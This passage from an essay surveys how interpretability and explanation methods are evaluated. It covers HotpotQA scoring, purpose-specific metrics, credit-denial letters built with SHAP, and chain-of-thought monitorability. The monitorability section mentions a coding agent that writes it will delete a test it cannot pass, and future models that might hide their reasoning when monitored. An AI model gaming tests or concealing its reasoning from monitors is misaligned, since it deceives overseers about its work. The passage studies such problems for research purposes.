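A short deadline is also a poor test of exploratory work because successes are rare. Suppose each exploratory project has a 5% chance of leading to something important, and that this chance is enough to justify its cost. With 20 such projects, there is still a 36% chance that none succeeds. A funder who then concluded that the research was worthless would often be wrong.

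A paper's practical benefit may also come through someone else's work. In 2021, Geva and colleagues' description of a model's memory would have scored low on both concreteness and validation, so judged alone it failed the standard of actionability. A year later it helped inspire the editing method ROME, which might not have succeeded without it.

Comparing a method with today's alternatives can also undervalue it if those alternatives are getting worse. If models increasingly reason without writing anything down, a monitor that works less well than reading the chain of thought in 2026 may work better two years later. Potts expects behavioural tests to become less reliable too. If he had to assess a model's risks, he would rely on those tests for now, but he would also invest in interpretability for when they begin to fail.

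Basic research can still be tested. DeepMind's prediction about SAE classifiers was useful because it could have turned out wrong, and testing it would have been informative even if nobody had wanted the classifier. Cammarata's claim allows a similar test. If most neurons have one main job, people who know a neuron's job should be able to predict how the model's behavior will change when researchers switch that neuron off. An experiment could check those predictions before anyone finds a practical use for them.

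## Should there be one standard or one for each purpose?

Agreement that explanations should be useful would still leave researchers without a common ranking. To converge further, they could:

- rank all methods by a single score;
- report several scores side by side without combining them;
- build a separate benchmark for each purpose;
- agree only on rules for stating and testing claims.

### How a single score wears out

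A single score produces a clear winner. By design, ERASER and SAEBench do not rank methods this way, but the HotpotQA leaderboard does. In HotpotQA, a system reads a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, then gives an answer and selects the sentences that support it as its explanation. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which multiplies the scores for the answer by the scores for the sentences.

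In a simple case, a system that scores 0.6 for its answers and 0.8 for its sentences has a joint score of 0.48. If its answer score rises to 0.8, the joint score rises to 0.64, even though the explanations are no better.

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues had 75 people rate ten real systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. One artificial system gave the correct answers along with exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked. This gave it a perfect joint F1, but participants rated seven of the real systems as more usable.

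The score also seemed to become less valid as developers used it. When Schuff and colleagues compared systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings was moderately positive at first, then fell, and became negative for some ratings. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, since developers build later systems to raise the score and nobody has checked whether it is still valid for those systems.

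This evidence is thin because the ten systems are spread over about three years, leaving only a few in each window, and only five people rated each system. Later systems may also have been closer to each other in quality, which would weaken the correlation even if the score were just as valid as before. Still, Schuff and colleagues sensibly conclude that anyone who ranks explanations by an automatic score should keep checking it against new human ratings.

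### Several scores without an average

Schuff and colleagues would replace the single ranking with Pareto fronts. A system is on the first front if no other system does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Removing those systems and repeating the comparison gives the second front. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for usability, B scores 0.6 and 0.7, and C scores 0.5 and 0.6. A and B are both on the first front, because each beats the other on one score. C is on the second, because B beats it on both.

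This avoids having to decide how to weigh usability against faithfulness, but it leaves many systems tied. When Schuff and colleagues ranked their 15 systems by six human measures, eight tied for first. These included a system that was 63rd on the official leaderboard and an artificial system that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences.

Nobody would want a question-answering system that answers at random, yet one reached the first front, presumably because doing well on one or two of the measures is enough. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit this by optimising a single score. To rule such a system out, someone has to decide that correct answers matter more than, say, low mental effort, and that depends on what people want the system for.

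### Starting from the purpose

Freiesleben and König argue that an explanation's purpose should determine the metric, which researchers can then use to compare methods with the same purpose. They consider it a misconception that one technique, with the right settings, could give the best explanation for every goal.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also decline to propose a universal benchmark, because tasks and users vary too much between domains. They want each evaluation to specify the task, the people involved, what counts as success, and which trade-offs are acceptable. For example, a regulator's audit might need explanations that stay stable when the input changes slightly, while a developer who is debugging interactively might accept less stable explanations to get them faster.

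This approach rules out any ranking across purposes. It also assumes that researchers can tell from the purpose which metric to use. Credit-denial notices are a good test of that assumption, because the law defines their purpose.

### What should a refusal letter say?

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant its "principal reasons". The duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements the act. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method for picking the reasons. In 2025 the federal regulator withdrew guidance that had explicitly applied these duties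 to complex algorithms, but the duties still stand.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing such notices:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use SHAP's averaging to divide the difference in risk score between this profile and the applicant among the factors.
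4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure for producing explanations also implies a metric. Among letters with a fixed number of reasons, the procedure always picks the one that does best on a particular test. The test resets many groups of the applicant's factors to the reference values and measures how closely the fall in risk tracks the share of the letter's reasons in each group. The bank's researchers had in effect chosen a faithfulness metric, so one can ask whether the law supports their choice.

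The legal setting helps a good deal with the reference profile. In an invented example, an applicant earns $30,000 and has six years of credit history. The model adds one point of risk for every $5,000 of income she lacks compared with the reference, and one for every two years of credit history she lacks.

| Reference profile | Risk from income | Risk from credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: $45,000, 7 years | **3** | 0.5 |
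| Strong: $60,000, 20 years | 6 | **7** |

Compared with the strong profile, her main problem is a short credit history, although the bank lends to people with only one more year of history than she has. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. The letter has to explain why the bank refused her rather than approving her, and should show where she fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a stronger one, at the 75th percentile for each input.

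The law doesn't require this choice, however, because the other official example compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants. The argument for the approval line therefore depends more on the letter's purpose than on the text of the rule.

The legal setting is less helpful when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4 only when both are present. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5.

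| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | **4** |
| High use of credit | 2 | **4** |
| Missed payments | **3** | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | **2.5** | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But if the bank had wrong data about her use of credit, correcting that entry would lower her risk the most, and the letter would give her no reason to check it.

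Ranking by the last column can fail too. Suppose the 4 points apply if *either* of the first two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one would not remove the points, so each factor gets a 0 and neither appears in the letter, although together they account for the largest part of her risk.

Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is a good reason to use the bank's procedure if "principal" means responsible for the largest share, but the law doesn't say it means that. Congress also wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors, so even a single letter has more than one purpose. Knowing the setting narrowed the choice of metric but didn't settle it. A regulator could answer the specific question that remains, for example by requiring lenders to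 name factors that act together as a pair.

### Can a reader catch misbehaviour?

Some AI safety researchers have moved towards a purpose-built measure for the reasoning that models write before they answer. They ask whether someone who reads this reasoning can detect misbehaviour, which they call monitorability, rather than whether the reasoning is faithful in general. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning may catch misbehaviour that monitoring actions alone would miss.

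Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. A coding agent might misdescribe how it found a bug but write that it will delete the test it can't pass. Its reasoning is partly false, but it gives the monitor the information it needs. But a completely faithful account might be too technical for the monitor to follow.

Several papers from 2026 use a score that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. *OwlSight* (2026) gives the formulas. Take the earlier test in which the prompt contains a hint that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer (the figures here are invented):

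1. Run the model many times with and without the hint. It gives the professor's answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without it.
2. Estimate how many of those answers the hint caused. The difference is 40 points, so the hint must account for at least 40/60, or two thirds, of the professor's answers in the hinted runs.
3. Count how often the monitor blames the hint for such an answer. If it does so half the time, divide 0.5 by two thirds to get 0.75. The maximum is 1.
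4. Multiply by a rate that measures how well the monitor avoids false alarms. If that is 0.9, the final score is 0.675.

The score leaves out cases where the hint doesn't make the answer more common, since the monitor would have nothing to detect.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this score uses overall frequencies, although the aim is to detect the particular answers that would not have occurred without the hint. Suppose the professor's answer appears in 60 of 100 hinted runs. The hint caused 40 of these answers, and the other 20 would have occurred anyway. If the monitor flags 30 answers, all 30 could be ones the hint caused, or only 10 could be, with the other 20 being those that would have occurred anyway. Step 3 gives 0.75 in both cases, although the monitor caught three quarters of the answers the hint caused in the first case and one quarter in the second.

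Other researchers measure monitorability differently. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score from the benchmark MonitorBench. This score resembles step 3 but has no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect 1, while Guan and colleagues' score would give it 0. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines its score without hints, based on whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything the model needed to reach its output.

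Some researchers even disagree about what the score describes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says it depends on the monitor. The formula supports the second view, because a better monitor would raise the score without any change to the model.

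Results from 2026 suggest that readable reasoning doesn't guarantee successful monitoring. Li and colleagues had three open models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model, the jury's verdicts were right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. There was still some evidence that the written reasoning reflected the model's computation. Removing an internal direction associated with one step of the reasoning changed 15 of 59 answers, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11.

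In their other experiment, the monitor correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from those it hadn't. Seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change.

Neither experiment separates the two properties cleanly. Fifteen changed answers are not many more than 11, and judging a security analysis requires expertise that a monitor might not need to spot cheating. In the hint experiment, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success may have had little to do with the reasoning. But the experiments illustrate why a good result on one property can't replace a test of the other.

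Monitorability scores may also become less reliable over time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning, for instance if they know that someone is monitoring it. For now, rival monitorability scores are easier to compare than rival definitions of faithfulness. Two researchers who disagree about false alarms can calculate both scores from the same runs and see whether the difference matters.

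### Shared rules for claims

Several proposals from 2026 would regulate what researchers conclude from a test, whatever metric they use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want claims about a model's insides stated in causal terms. They use a ladder of three kinds of evidence, which they illustrate with models that refuse harmful requests:

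| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity predicts refusals | Researchers can read off refusal at this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change works under the tested conditions | This is *the* mechanism, or it works on new attacks |
| For one harmful request the model obeyed, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other requests |

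In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supports. Those claims aren't necessarily wrong, because the study assigned common verbs such as "encodes" to a rung of the ladder, and many researchers use these verbs loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's immature vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

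They also reply to the pragmatic view that success on a well-chosen task is enough. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. That is a fair demand when a safety team wants to rely on a method in new situations, but Joshi and colleagues admit that evidence for the top rung is exceptionally difficult to obtain.

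Their rules allow for different purposes. Researchers building a classifier only need a representation in which a straight boundary separates the classes. Those steering a model need to find the group of dimensions that carries a concept, and those editing one piece of knowledge need to isolate individual elements. Everyone would use the same vocabulary, but how strong the evidence must be would depend on the task.

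Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation system in which a neuron determines that "the doctor" becomes the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male, the neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit the training data, but they predict different behaviour for sentences about female doctors, so researchers can test which is right.

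Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. Attention fails all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility, partly because features found with one kind of text may not carry over to another. Probing is reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Concept bottleneck models, which predict expert-chosen concepts and then base their output on them, are falsifiable but not predictive. These marks are the researchers' own assessments, not experimental results, so they are best read as a list of weaknesses to investigate.

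Li and colleagues propose attaching a "licensing statement" to each claim about oversight. The statement names the property claimed and the material researchers examined, and marks each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Suppose a company tests a monitor on a model's raw reasoning but gives outside auditors only a summary. The statement would show that the company had assumed, but not tested, that the monitor also works on summaries.

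*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. Its example is the series of conflicting explanations of small networks trained on mathematical groups. It proposes an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on, and could alert people who rely on a claim if one of its assumptions proved false.

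Lan and colleagues expect the objection that standards restrict creative research. They answer that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and "Guides, not Doctrines". They also argue that even if practical results are enough, somebody still has to define success. A claim that a method "steers well" means little unless the method is tested under conditions that represent how people will use it.

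Lan and colleagues' best precedent is MIAME, a biology standard that specifies what researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity, so that others can interpret and repeat them. Biologists could adopt it without studying the same genes. The platform's weak point is participation, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet and that checking other people's work brings little prestige.

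Shared rules don't provide the ranking that made benchmarks so effective in speech recognition. A paper could make a modest claim, test it properly and still present a method that helps nobody. Moshkovitz and colleagues try to prevent this with a checklist for papers. Its five criteria are a clear definition, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application and an evaluation with its intended users. They don't know of any paper that meets all five, though they say earlier research has met each one separately.

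### Would the field still be divided?

If debugging, recourse, auditing and safety each had its own benchmark, explanation research might remain as divided as it is today. A method's good result on one benchmark would be little evidence of how well it would do on another, and researchers in different areas could continue to ignore each other.

Under Freiesleben and König's rule, methods with the same purpose would become comparable. Teams with the same goal now often use different tests, but a purpose-first system would require them to use the same one. Researchers could also test one method for several purposes. If SHAP did well at auditing and badly at recourse, those separate results would be more useful to a bank than their average. Separate tests for each purpose would also reduce the risk of a monoculture.

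This reply is convincing only if researchers can't invent purposes as freely as they now invent metrics. A team could define a purpose so narrowly that only its own method suits it. That is harder when someone outside the team sets the purpose. Regulation B existed long before the bank's procedure, and a developer who needs to catch a misbehaving model has no reason to favor one team's method.

Too many benchmarks would also leave each with too few entrants, a problem the BlackboxNLP contest already had. Starting with a few widely shared purposes therefore makes more sense than building a benchmark for every question a user might ask.

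Shared rules could then connect those benchmarks. Scores for refusal letters and monitorability will never be on the same scale, but in both cases a reader could check what the researchers claimed, tested and assumed.
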